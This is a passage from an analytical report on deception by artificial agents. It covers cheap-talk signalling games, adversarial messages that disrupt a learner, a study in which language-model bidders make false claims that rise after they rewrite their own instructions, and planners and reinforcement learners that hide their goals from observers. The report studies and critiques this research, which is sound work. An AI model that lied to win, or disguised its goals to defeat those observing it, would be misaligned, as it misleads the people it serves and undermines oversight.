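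The agents started with random estimates and no shared code but ended up close to equilibrium. Even at the worst levels of bias, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response. Condorelli and Furlan measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1 much like the information index for the Lausanne robots. Messages became steadily less informative as the bias grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled on the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this six-value version of the game.

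When the sender's bias was below 0.1, the agents communicated less than they could have. Because the values are 0.2 apart, a sender with such a small bias would rather have the receiver pick the true value than the next one up. Exact honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the agents reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they already used the code that is best for biases just above 0.1. In that code, one message stands for the lowest value, another for the next two and a third for the top three, which preserves about 56% of the information. Agents that explored for longer came closer to the best equilibrium, so some of the vagueness was probably due to imperfect learning.

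Condorelli and Furlan write that people in laboratory versions of the game also communicate slightly less than the theory allows. The comparison is questionable because the main study they cite for it, by Cai and Wang, is titled "Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games".

### A sender that never stops exaggerating

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied a different pairing, in which only the sender learned and the receiver always knew the sender's current strategy and responded optimally. Its example is a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts, who work out how the algorithm behaves faster than it changes.

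They prove that once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring values, the sender cannot settle on any equilibrium of the game. In their simulations, with 21 values and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender lumped the highest values together and kept changing its messages for the rest. For each low value, it learned to send the message for a higher value, because the receiver's response to that message was closer to its preferred response. It then switched to the message for a still higher value when the true value was the higher one. The message for the lowest value was eventually sent almost only at random, while the sender was exploring, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and responded with about 0.5. That was close to the sender's preferred response when the true value was near the middle, so the sender began to use the message there, and the cycle continued.

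The sender constantly exaggerates in this game but never fools the receiver, because the receiver always interprets each message according to how the sender is currently using it. Both agents did better on average than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. With a slower receiver, a borrowed message would keep its old meaning for a while and mislead the receiver until it adjusted. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative in that case, but they have tested only receivers that learn faster than the sender.

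Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled down and this sender did not, perhaps partly because the agents explored differently. Condorelli and Furlan reduced exploration towards zero, which eventually freezes whatever the agents have learned, while Calvano and colleagues always kept a small share of random messages.

Exaggeration can also appear without any conflict of interest. Suppose the sender has no bias but sends a random message 20% of the time. After a report of 0.10, the receiver does best to respond with 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, because the report may be random. A sender that observes 0.10 can correct for this by reporting 0, to which the receiver responds with 0.10. Both agents gain from the misreport. As the sender does this for more values, the messages near the two ends of the range start to merge. In 1,000 simulations without bias that began with babbling, the sender's final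 code delivered between 98% and 99.5% of the benefit of full honesty. The benefit never reached 100%, even in simulations where the sender started out fully honest. A message that differs from what the sender observed is therefore weak evidence of deception.

### When communication breaks down

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) set the game on a circle, with neural networks as agents. The sender and the receiver each have a target point where they want the receiver's response to land, and the angle between the two targets is the bias. Their interests coincide at 0 degrees, while at 180 degrees every step towards one target is a step away from the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents could learn to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted, and that they communicated more when their interests overlapped more.

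Even this was progress, because earlier researchers had mostly reported failures when they trained agents with conflicting interests to communicate, for example in negotiation games. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes similar failures with ordinary cheap talk in sequential social dilemmas, games played over many steps in which selfish behaviour benefits each agent but hurts the group.

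Such failures may mean that the sender has learned to withhold information, or that the agents never worked out a code. The robots in Lausanne could turn off their lights, but a sender in these games has to send something every round, so its equivalent of silence is a message unrelated to the state of the world. Independently trained agents have enough trouble learning to communicate that *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds training objectives that directly encourage speakers to be informative and listeners to respond. Showing that a sender is withholding information requires a comparison with the same agents when their interests are aligned, such as Condorelli and Furlan's runs with zero bias.

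Silence can also be informative. Calvano and colleagues note that if receivers take silence to mean there is no news, they keep to their default response. An unbiased sender then quickly learns to stay silent when the true value is average, because that response is exactly right.

### Telling misleading messages from ignored ones

A message cannot mislead a receiver that ignores it, but experimenters can easily overlook this because messages can look meaningful even when they have no effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple games in which a table of payoffs determined each agent's reward, and let them send messages without any penalty to their reward. In one scenario, agents' messages predicted what they would do next but did not influence the other agent.

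Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They found that most existing measures detected only positive signalling. Signalling without listening can arise as a by-product of the task and the design of the agent's network, and in the terms used here, such messages are cues.

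Checking whether certain messages tend to go with certain actions by the receiver over many games is not a reliable way to tell whether the receiver is listening. Suppose the payoffs change at random in every game and the sender always truthfully announces its next move. The receiver picks the best reply, which is the first action in half of the games and the second in the other half. Averaged over all the games, its actions seem unrelated to the messages, even though it uses the message to choose its action every time.

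Lowe and colleagues instead hold the rest of a game fixed, replace the message with each possible alternative and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. For example, if a receiver chooses the first of two actions with 90% probability after one message and 10% after the other, and both messages are equally common, the message carries 0.53 bits of information about the action. If the probabilities are the same after both messages, it carries none.

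This test detects influence but not deception, because an honest warning and a false alarm can be equally influential. Lowe and colleagues mention a concurrent study that rewarded agents for causal influence on others and found that they performed better in several settings. Such a reward alone does not distinguish informing another agent from misleading it, so Noukhovitch and colleagues separate communication from manipulation.

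Comparing payoffs helps to show whether messages exploit the receiver. They do if the sender gains from the channel while the receiver does worse than it would without one. The receiver's payoff can be compared with that of a receiver trained without the channel, like the Lausanne robots that could not see blue light, or with the payoff from babbling. Scrambling the messages would not give a fair comparison, because a receiver that has come to rely on them would do badly even if they had been honest.

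One of Condorelli and Furlan's results meets this standard, which is close to Mitri's strict definition of deception. In most of their simulations, both agents did at least as well as with babbling. But when low values of *x* were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than with babbling and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses. That cannot fully explain the result, because a receiver that responds in the best way to its messages never does worse than one that ignores them. The receiver must have kept following messages that it would have done better to ignore, perhaps because it stopped exploring too early. This result is the best candidate for emergent deception among these cheap-talk experiments, but it would be more convincing if it persisted with longer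 exploration.

Researchers can also train a sender to do harm, in which case they have specified the deception, if it is deception at all. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, an adversary could only send messages to another learning agent. It could not hide anything from the victim, change the victim's rewards or see the victim's actions. The victim would have lost nothing by ignoring the messages, yet the adversary significantly affected its performance during training and afterwards. The adversary did harm by interfering with function approximation, which is how the victim's network generalises from situations it has encountered to new ones. This resembles jamming more than lying, because a message can disrupt learning without pointing the victim towards anything untrue. The result also shows that agents do not automatically learn to ignore useless messages.

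### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Unlike the agents discussed so far, large language models start with language and many human examples of bluffing. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of these models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and reported that deception emerges spontaneously as the models adapt to competition.

In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and is instructed to consider whether each one explicitly promised to meet the requirements. It never finds out whether the winner keeps its promises, so lying can greatly improve a bidder's chances at almost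 no risk.

After a session, a bidder reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions once. The model's weights stay the same, and no bidder reproduces or dies. An "evolutionarily stable strategy" is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common in a population. Ying and colleagues apply the term to deception, but their experiment had no population in which to test this.

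A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compared each statement with the bidder's true profile. Its judgements agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions, so it probably spotted false claims reliably. The table shows averages over the six models tested when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts won | 0.06 | 0.37 |
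| Share of sessions with a false claim | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of turns with a false claim | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The models were already making false claims in most sessions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how deception first arises. Some of the increase may also come from longer conversations. The "before" figures are identical to those from a baseline in which each bidder made a single pitch, whereas the rewriting procedure uses sessions of five rounds.

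The share of contracts won is especially suspect. In the baseline, the two bidders' shares never add up to more than 0.16, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. In the multi-round sessions without rewriting, the shares always add up to 1, so the average bidder won half of its contracts. If the rewritten strategies competed in that format, winning 37% would be no improvement. The false-claim figures are also inconsistent. If each session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a false claim must equal the share of turns with one, but the baseline figures are 0.88 for sessions and 0.48 for turns.

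Ying and colleagues also tested an added instruction that told the bidder not to lie because getting caught would ruin its reputation. They ran this test with three models on ten scenarios, and only under rules that explicitly allowed deception. The share of turns with a false claim fell to about 0.40, compared with as much as 0.82 when bidders reflected without guidance. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as the greater "rhetorical intensity" that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of falsehoods. Gemini won every contract under this instruction, but it was still lying, so the result doesn't show that honesty wins.

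So deception was more widespread by one measure and less widespread by another than in the honesty-guided group. The study also lacks the most important control, a group of bidders that rewrite their instructions without learning whether they won. If false claims increased just as much in that group, competition would not be the cause.

Counting false claims also doesn't show that they misled the client. Researchers could easily adapt Lowe and colleagues' method to test this. They would replace one false claim in a transcript with the truth and check whether the client chooses someone else.

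A language model that revises its instructions can draw on what it has learned from human writing about sales and negotiation, so one round of reflection may bring out a strategy that the model already had. By contrast, reinforcement learning and the evolution of the Lausanne robots adjust the numbers that control behaviour, and they can produce misleading signals in agents that start out behaving at random.

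It also differs from prompting a model and observing what it does. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, placed language-model agents in fixed roles without training them further. One risk they describe is that an agent in a cooperative team withholds or distorts its private information to increase its own payoff. They call such risks "emergent" because the risks arise from the interaction between agents, whereas emergent deception in a robot or a reinforcement learner arises through selection or training. Ying and colleagues' bidders fall in between, since the outcome of a session changes how they behave, but only through text that they write themselves. Copying the winners' instructions into new bidders over many generations would bring the experiment much closer to evolution.

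## How can a planned path hide its goal?

An agent that sends no messages still reveals information by moving. A van that turns north at a junction is probably not heading for the depot in the south. Its movement is a cue if the driver only wants to reach the destination, but becomes a signal when the driver chooses the route for its effect on an observer. Inferring an agent's goal from its movements is called goal recognition.

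Deceptive path-planning tries to prevent goal recognition, for instance so that robbers cannot tell where a cash truck is going. Designers write the deception into the planner's objective. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for example, includes a separate deception term in the function that its planner minimises. Although the deception is designed, such planners show what an optimiser can exploit in an observer, because the observer's inference is also written as a formula. Evolution or reinforcement learning could find the same weaknesses without the formula.

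### From costs to probabilities

Observers usually expect an agent to take an efficient path to its goal. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) asked six people to draw how a robot would normally move to a goal, and all six drew a straight line. To observers with this expectation, a step that would be wasteful on the way to one goal is evidence that the agent is heading for another.

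Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the cost of the cheapest route from *x* to *y*. An agent started at *s*, has spent *k* so far and is now at *n*. If it is going to goal *g*, its trip will cost at least *k* + *d*(*n*, *g*), compared with *d*(*s*, *g*) for the best route. Since *k* is the same for every goal, it makes no difference to the ranking and can be dropped. That leaves the cost difference

Δ(*g*) = *d*(*n*, *g*) − *d*(*s*, *g*)

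The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses this measure, which simplifies an earlier method that compared the lowest-cost plan containing all the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan leaving out at least some of them. The simpler version needs only the agent's start and current position, so the goal probabilities at every point on a map can be calculated before the agent sets off.

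A common way to turn costs into probabilities is

P(*g* | *n*) ∝ P(*g*) · exp(−Δ(*g*) / α)

where P(*g*) is how probable the goal seemed at the start and α is how much inefficiency the observer expects. Dragan and colleagues in effect set α to 1 and treat all goals as equally likely at the start. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, use a related formula that lets α vary and also gives some weight to routes that are not the cheapest.

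Suppose the real goal and a decoy are each 10 units from the start and 8 units from each other. The agent is now 5 units from the real goal and 3 from the decoy, so the cost differences are −5 for the real goal and −7 for the decoy. With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the observer gives the real goal a probability of 12%. With α = 10, the observer gives it 45%.

### The last deceptive point

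Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the point on a path after which every step is truthful. The agent wants this point to come late, so that an observer has less time to send guards to the right place.

To find it, let the agent travel from the decoy to the real goal by the cheapest route. Call the cost of that route *c*, the cost from the start to the real goal *a*, and the cost from the start to the decoy *b*. When the agent is *x* away from the real goal, it is *c* − *x* away from the decoy. The two goals are equally probable when their cost differences are equal:

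*x* − *a* = (*c* − *x*) − *b*

*x* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

With costs of 8, 10 and 10, this tipping point is 4 units from the real goal. With α = 1, the probability of the real goal is 12% one unit before the tipping point and 88% one unit after it.

No detour can bring the last deceptive point any closer to the real goal. If routes cost the same in both directions, and the lowest-cost route between the real goal and the decoy costs *c*, then a point *x* away from the real goal must be at least *c* − *x* away from the decoy. Otherwise, a route through that point would cost less than *c*. So at any point closer to the real goal than the tipping point is, the real goal is more probable than the decoy, whatever path the agent took to get there.

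A decoy is more useful the closer it puts the tipping point to the real goal. If the decoy in the example were 14 units from the start, the tipping point would be only 2 units from the real goal. If it were 2 units from the start, on the way to the real goal, the tipping point would be at the decoy itself, 8 units from the real goal. When there are several possible decoys, the planner uses the one that makes this distance smallest. On a grid, there may be no location exactly at the tipping point, so the agent has to use one slightly farther away.

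Masters and Sardina measure a path's deceptiveness by how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed at its last deceptive point. In the example, the agent has completed 6 of 10 units by that point. Circling the decoy would prolong the deception without increasing this figure.

### Hiding the real goal or showing a false one

Masters and Sardina take two kinds of deception from the literature on military deception and magic. "Hiding the real" means the real goal is no more probable than some other goal. "Showing the false" means a false goal is more probable than the real one. These correspond roughly to concealment and falsification.

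The simplest way to show a false goal is to go to the decoy first. Masters and Sardina mention robot "squirrels", built by Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin, that visited empty food caches when they believed a competitor was watching. These robots kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not deceive.

An agent can also go directly to the tipping point and then on to its goal. This path is shorter, but some of its steps may be truthful. Masters and Sardina tried two refinements. In one, the agent favours the decoy's side whenever it has a choice of routes. The other removes every truthful location before the tipping point from the search.

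They tested all four strategies on 50 problems based on video-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals at random locations. The table shows each strategy's average path cost and the share of its paths that were deceptive at two stages on the way to the radius within which every path is truthful.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route to the goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
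| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the tipping point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Tipping point, favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Tipping point, no truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last route is designed to score 100%, and it was only 15% longer than the shortest route, while going to the decoy first was 74% longer. It took about 700 times as long to compute as the straight route to the tipping point, mainly because the planner worked out probabilities during the search instead of looking them up.

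In 40% of the problems, the most efficient route counted as "deceptive" at its halfway point, although nobody had chosen it to mislead. Under this report's definition, such a route is only an ambiguous cue.

The observer in these tests was the formula, which doesn't account for how the agent reached its current position. In the example, an agent that has passed through the decoy is now 1 unit beyond it and 7 from the real goal. The formula gives the real goal a probability of about 0.2%, but a person would realise that an agent that kept going past the decoy probably wasn't heading there. Masters and Sardina point out this difference.

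### Plans that fit several goals

If an observer can see the whole path, the agent's arrival always reveals its goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, consider an observer who sees only part of what the agent does but knows what plans it can make. They define a *k*-ambiguous plan as one that hides the real goal among at least *k* candidates. For example, if the observer sees a robot take a jar from a shelf but can't tell which jar, the plan may fit three different recipes. Kulkarni and her colleagues tested their planner on three standard planning problems and demonstrated it on a mobile robot in a cooking task.

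Counting the goals that are consistent with a plan doesn't show how probable each one is. A robot's plan may be consistent with three recipes, but if two of them would require it to do something absurd next, an observer who expects efficiency would have a good idea which one it is making.

When goals aren't physical locations, a planner can replace distance with the number or cost of the actions still needed. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues also extend deception beyond routes. One of their methods uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any plan for a given goal.

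### Testing the paths on people

Dragan and colleagues first asked six novices and a professional animator to design deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In 67% of cases, the novices exaggerated the disc's movement towards the wrong goal. They made it switch between goals in 14% of cases and kept its path ambiguous in 5%.

All three strategies can be written as optimisation problems using the probability formula. An exaggerated path maximises the decoy's probability, summed over the movement. A switching path maximises the probability of each goal in turn, and an ambiguous path keeps the two probabilities as close together as possible. The planner starts with a straight line and repeatedly bends it in whichever direction improves the objective.

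In a comparison of the three, 313 people each watched a clip that stopped partway and guessed where the disc was going. The exaggerated path produced the most wrong guesses, as the formula had predicted, followed by the ambiguous one, and all the differences were significant. Many people were also very confident that the ambiguous path was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other, which the formula had not predicted.

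The formula also did not produce one novice's tactic of hovering around the decoy before leaving it. In another study, with 234 people, a path that used this tactic fooled people for longer than the planner's path or the animator's. By the last of three stopping points, 65% of those watching the planner's smooth curve guessed the goal correctly.

The method also worked on a robot arm with seven joints, reaching for one of two bottles. People who saw the arm switch to the other bottle often found an innocent explanation, such as that it had been adjusting its angle. In a game where 12 people tried to grab the bottle before the robot did, only 7 thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Their trust in the robot fell and their rating of it as an opponent rose, though the sample is very small. The robot had moved predictably in two practice rounds, which gave people a good reason to trust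 its movements.

The same mathematics can make a robot easier to understand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, bend a robot's path away from what an observer would expect to reveal its real goal sooner. When there are two possible goals, this legible path is the exaggerated path with the decoy and the real goal swapped. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, plan both legible and illegible motion when there are several observers.

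A planner that gradually bends a straight line can miss a much better route on the other side of an obstacle. Savas and colleagues avoid this by using linear programming to calculate the best policy for the whole map, which also lets them handle actions with uncertain outcomes. Their planner first minimises a penalty for revealing the goal, then picks the quickest of the equally deceptive solutions.

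They compared their exaggerated routes with three alternatives on a grid with obstacles and two goals, showing 320 people one partial route each. Their planner caused wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as Dragan's method. Going to the decoy first also worked well here. The degrees of freedom in their overall statistical test match three methods and 240 people, so the test probably left out one of the four methods.

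A second study, with 240 people, used four possible goals. The new planner did significantly better than the decoy-first method, whose route happened to be the shortest one. It did not differ significantly from Dragan's method in how often people's first guess was wrong. But when people could also name a second choice, they missed the real goal significantly more often with the new planner than with Dragan's method. This would matter if an observer had enough guards for two places.

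An agent also needs spare time to deceive. In a simulation using real traffic speeds in Manhattan, Savas and colleagues required the agent to have at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. It took a shortest route when the limit was 30 minutes, but headed for the decoy first when the limit was 40 minutes.

### Observers who expect to be deceived

The main weakness of the approach is its assumption that the observer doesn't expect deception. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that such an observer is naive, and they defend the assumption only for first or one-time encounters.

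An observer could respond by expecting the agent to be less efficient, which means using a larger α. As α increases, the probabilities of all goals approach their starting values whatever the agent does. Savas and colleagues found that their planner at first had to go closer to the decoy to mislead the observer, and eventually took a shortest route instead. By then the agent could not mislead the observer, but the observer also learned little from watching it.

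An observer does better to allow for deception. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the agent heads convincingly for the wrong one with probability *q*. An observer who knows *q* and sees the agent heading for goal A should believe that A is the real goal with probability 1 − *q*. If the agent deceives 10% of the time, its movements are still good evidence. If it deceives half the time, they provide no evidence. If it always deceives, the observer can identify the real goal by picking the one the agent isn't heading for.

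With three possible goals, an agent that always deceives reveals less than it would with two, because the observer can rule out only the goal it heads for. To reveal nothing, the agent should head for a goal chosen at random, which means deceiving two thirds of the time.

Dragan and colleagues model the two-goal case as a game in which the robot gains whatever the observer loses. The robot does best by deceiving half the time, and the observer then does equally well whether it trusts the robot or not. Hybrid equilibria between bluffing senders and sceptical receivers involve the same kind of balance.

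In a test of this strategy, 51 people each watched six movements up to the midpoint, guessed the goal and then saw the rest. Exaggeration fooled everyone the first time, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than constant exaggeration did. Over all six rounds, the mixed strategy caused the most wrong guesses.

That last result partly reflects the order of the rounds. The mixed strategy deceived in four of the six rounds, so a person who always trusted the robot would have been wrong two thirds of the time. Against an observer who played perfectly, it could succeed at most half the time in the long run. Dragan and colleagues likewise expect its advantage over the ambiguous path to disappear over many more rounds.

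An agent can also behave the same way whatever its goal is. With two goals, the tipping point is in the same place whichever one is real. In the earlier example with a decoy 14 units from the start, the point was 2 units from the real goal. If the decoy were the real goal instead, the formula would give (8 + 14 − 10) / 2 = 6 units from it, which is the same point because the goals are 8 units apart. An agent that always takes the same route to this point doesn't reveal which goal is real before it gets there, even to an observer who knows the method.

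Masters and Sardina's strategies rank differently against an observer who knows what the planner is doing. Going to the decoy first fooled their naive observer every time, but it would immediately reveal the goal to an informed one. Removing truthful steps can also reveal the goal, because it keeps the agent on the decoy's side of the map. The straight route to the tipping point had mediocre results in the tests, but it is the safest of these strategies against an informed observer.

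Masters and Sardina describe an experiment by Philip Root and colleagues that used a similar idea. Drones scouted a ground route while under surveillance, flying over every road that could carry military traffic, including the intended one. The defender could then do no better than choose among the routes at random.

### Observers that learn

Observers who are not told the planner's method may work it out from experience. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested this with a neural network as the observer. They first trained it on honest paths, so it initially predicted goals as if agents travelled efficiently. In each of 400 trips, it received the first 40% to 60% of the path and predicted which of five goals the agent was heading for. After each trip, they updated its connection strengths using the full path and the real goal.

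Fixed deceptive planners, including one from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), deceived the observer well at first but gradually lost their effect. The observer learned to associate their repeated opening moves with the real goal, even if those moves would have misled a new observer.

An agent that adjusted its path after each trip also became less effective at hiding its goal. It adapted to the observer's last prediction, but by the next trip the observer had learned from the agent's last path. To reduce this lag, Cao and colleagues added a second update after every two trips, which changes the agent's starting parameters so that its later adjustments work better against an observer that is also learning. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer assigned a lower probability to this agent's real goal than it did with any other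 method, but the agent's paths were slightly longer.

In a version where pirates chased the agent towards its predicted goal, they caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but their catch rate rose most slowly for the agent with the second update.

The agent also had the advantage of receiving the observer's probabilities for all five goals after each trip, which a security company would not normally get from robbers. The successful agent's paths became much more varied over time, so some of its success may have come simply from being unpredictable. Cao and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that chose at random from a fixed set of deceptive routes, which would need neither the observer's predictions nor any learning.

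## How do learning agents come to hide their goals?

A path planner works out a deceptive route from a map before it sets off, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover one by trial and error. An ordinary reward for reaching a goal doesn't encourage deception, so most researchers specify it, either by adding a term to the reward or by changing how the agent picks its actions.

### Penalising informative actions

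Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent, Alice, to reach one of two goals. A second agent, Bob, wants to reach the same goal but has to infer which one it is by watching her. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob. She maximises

E[reward] + β · I(A; G | S)

where I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action A and her goal G, given her position S. It measures how much an action reveals about the goal to an observer who can see where she is. To calculate it, take

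Σₐ π(a | s, g) · log₂ [π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s)]

and average over her goals and the positions she visits. Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that she takes action a at position s when her goal is g, and π₀(a | s) is the average of that probability over all goals. If she behaves the same way whatever her goal is, the information is zero. If she always goes left for one goal and right for the other, each action carries 1 bit, which is enough to identify one of two equally likely goals.

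A positive β rewards Alice for revealing her goal, and a negative β penalises her for it. Setting β to zero makes her an ordinary learner, which serves as a control.

On a five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner, Alices with a negative β went up as far as they could before turning sideways, while those with a positive β turned sideways at once. The routes were equally short, so hiding the goal did not slow Alice down.

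Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to race her. They trained five Alices at each value of β and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob's results. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. The control Alices, which mixed the two strategies at random, fell in between, so the effect of hiding was somewhat smaller when compared with ordinary behaviour.

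In a second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She needed a key to open the right door, and could pick up either a key for that door or, on the longer route, a master key. Bob had a shorter path to the doors, so he could win if he learned the goal early. Without the penalty, Alice never took the master key, and Bob won or tied almost every race. With a β of −0.25, she learned to take it in about half of the training runs, and Bob then won or tied much less than half the time.

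The penalty encourages Alice to hide her goal but discourages her from consistently faking it, since always heading for the wrong one of two goals reveals the right one. Bob would probably have learned to see through such a trick, because he trained against Alice after her own training had finished. This makes him much harder to fool than the naive formulas used to test path planners.

### Keeping several goals plausible

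In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the agent chooses actions. The agent has a Q-function for its real goal and one for each decoy. Each estimates how much reward an action would eventually bring if that were the goal. For goal *i*, the agent adds up how far its actions so far have fallen short of the best available ones:

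Δᵢ = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′)]

This is zero if every step was ideal for goal *i*, and falls with every wasteful step. The shortfall replaces the cost difference in the path planners' probability formula, with α = 1.

Liu and colleagues' "ambiguity model" considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. Suppose there are two decoys and all three goals start equally likely. A step that is ideal for the real goal but wastes 2 units for each decoy gives the real goal a probability of 79%. A step that wastes half a unit for all three leaves each at 33%, so the agent chooses that one. The model also drops decoys that have become implausible, because trying to keep every goal plausible made the agent zigzag.

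Their "irrationality model" instead gives some weight to actions that make little sense for any of the goals.

They scored both models by subtracting the real goal's probability from that of the most likely decoy and averaging over the path. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the irrationality model −0.13, rising to −0.009 with more weight on irrationality. All the deceptive agents did significantly better than the honest one, but on average the observer still rated the real goal slightly more likely than the leading decoy. The most irrational agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

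### Practising on the right paths

For path planning, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-functions from a complete model of the environment. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found that the ambiguity model works badly when the agent has to learn the Q-functions by trial and error. The agent learns each Q-function by practising honest paths to the corresponding goal. It rarely visits the places in between, where an ambiguous path would take it, so its estimates there are poor.

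Lewis and Miller's solution is to train the Q-functions together while the agent behaves ambiguously. At each step, a separate learner for each goal proposes an action. The agent discards proposals that don't serve its real goal and chooses among the rest, favouring those that leave an observer uncertain. Its choices are fairly random at first and stricter later, and all the learners learn from the result.

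Its path cost was 1.1 times the minimum, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a model of the environment. It was about as deceptive as the version with a complete model.

Another test used a pirate that headed for whichever goal an agent seemed most likely to be pursuing and tried to intercept the agent. On grid maps, the pirate caught the new agent in 54.0% of trials and an honest agent in 64.5%. It caught the ambiguity model trained by trial and error in 79.5%, so that model did worse than the honest agent despite trying to deceive.

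The new agent did only modestly better than an honest one, partly because some of its deceptive moves backfired. Some made the pirate less confident without changing its best guess. Others convinced the pirate to head for a decoy that was already on its way to the real goal. In both cases, the agent lost time and the pirate barely changed course. The agent could not avoid these mistakes because it didn't take the pirate's location into account.

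### Carrying deception over to new maps

These agents would need retraining for a new map. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) tried to avoid this by representing a map as a graph of connected locations. A graph neural network can handle maps of any size because it applies the same calculation at every location, combining that location's data with its neighbours' data. For each location near the agent, the network receives the distances to the real goal and the decoy, whether the agent has been there, and how many steps remain.

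The agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 if it runs out of time. To discourage circling, it also gets a bonus only the first time it enters a location, and it loses its bonuses if it doesn't reach the goal in time. One policy was trained with a bonus for exaggeration, calculated as the decoy's probability minus the real goal's. In the earlier example, with the agent 5 units from the real goal and 3 from the decoy, this is about 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

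The other policy's bonus, for ambiguity, depends on distance:

1 − |distance to decoy − distance to real goal| / distance between the goals

At the same location, with the goals 8 units apart, this is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. It rises to 1 where the goals are equally far away. Fatemi and colleagues used distances because a bonus based on the observer's probabilities made training difficult.

Both policies were trained on six small grids with varying time limits. After training, the time limit controlled how deceptive the agent was. The agent took the shortest route when it had no spare steps, and made progressively larger detours with 30, 60 and 90 spare steps. Without further training, the policies also produced deceptive-looking paths on larger grids and in a simulated forest.

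The evidence that deception carries over to new maps is fairly weak, because it consists mainly of example paths. For the new grids, Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals by hand to show the policies at their best. The agent also needs more information than their description of "local perception" suggests. On the grids, it receives the length of the shortest route to each goal, and calculating that normally requires a map of the whole area. The forest is a better test in this respect, because the agent receives only straight-line distances there.

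### When the observer sees only part of the journey

Cao and colleagues used a learning observer that never saw more than the first 60% of an agent's path. They multiplied the agent's reward for arriving by 1 − P, where P was the probability that the observer assigned to the real goal. If P was 80%, the agent received only a fifth of the full reward for arriving. The agent had nothing to gain from hiding its goal in the last 40% of the journey, so a good strategy was to mislead the observer early and then go straight to the goal.

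A second training term pushed the observer's probabilities for the goals closer to equal. This conflicts slightly with the arrival reward, which is highest when the observer gives the real goal a probability of zero, because equal probabilities across five goals would give it 20%.

Other observers combine information from many journeys using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) tests this kind of adversary on a group containing real agents and decoys. Without a deception term, the adversary always found and attacked the real agents. With a weight of 0.02 or more on deception, the chosen decoys seemed more likely to be real. This is falsification, since the method leads the adversary to a specific wrong answer. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions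 in MDPs through Deception* (2024) also reports that inverse reinforcement learning has limitations when the observed behaviour is deceptive.

### Measuring success

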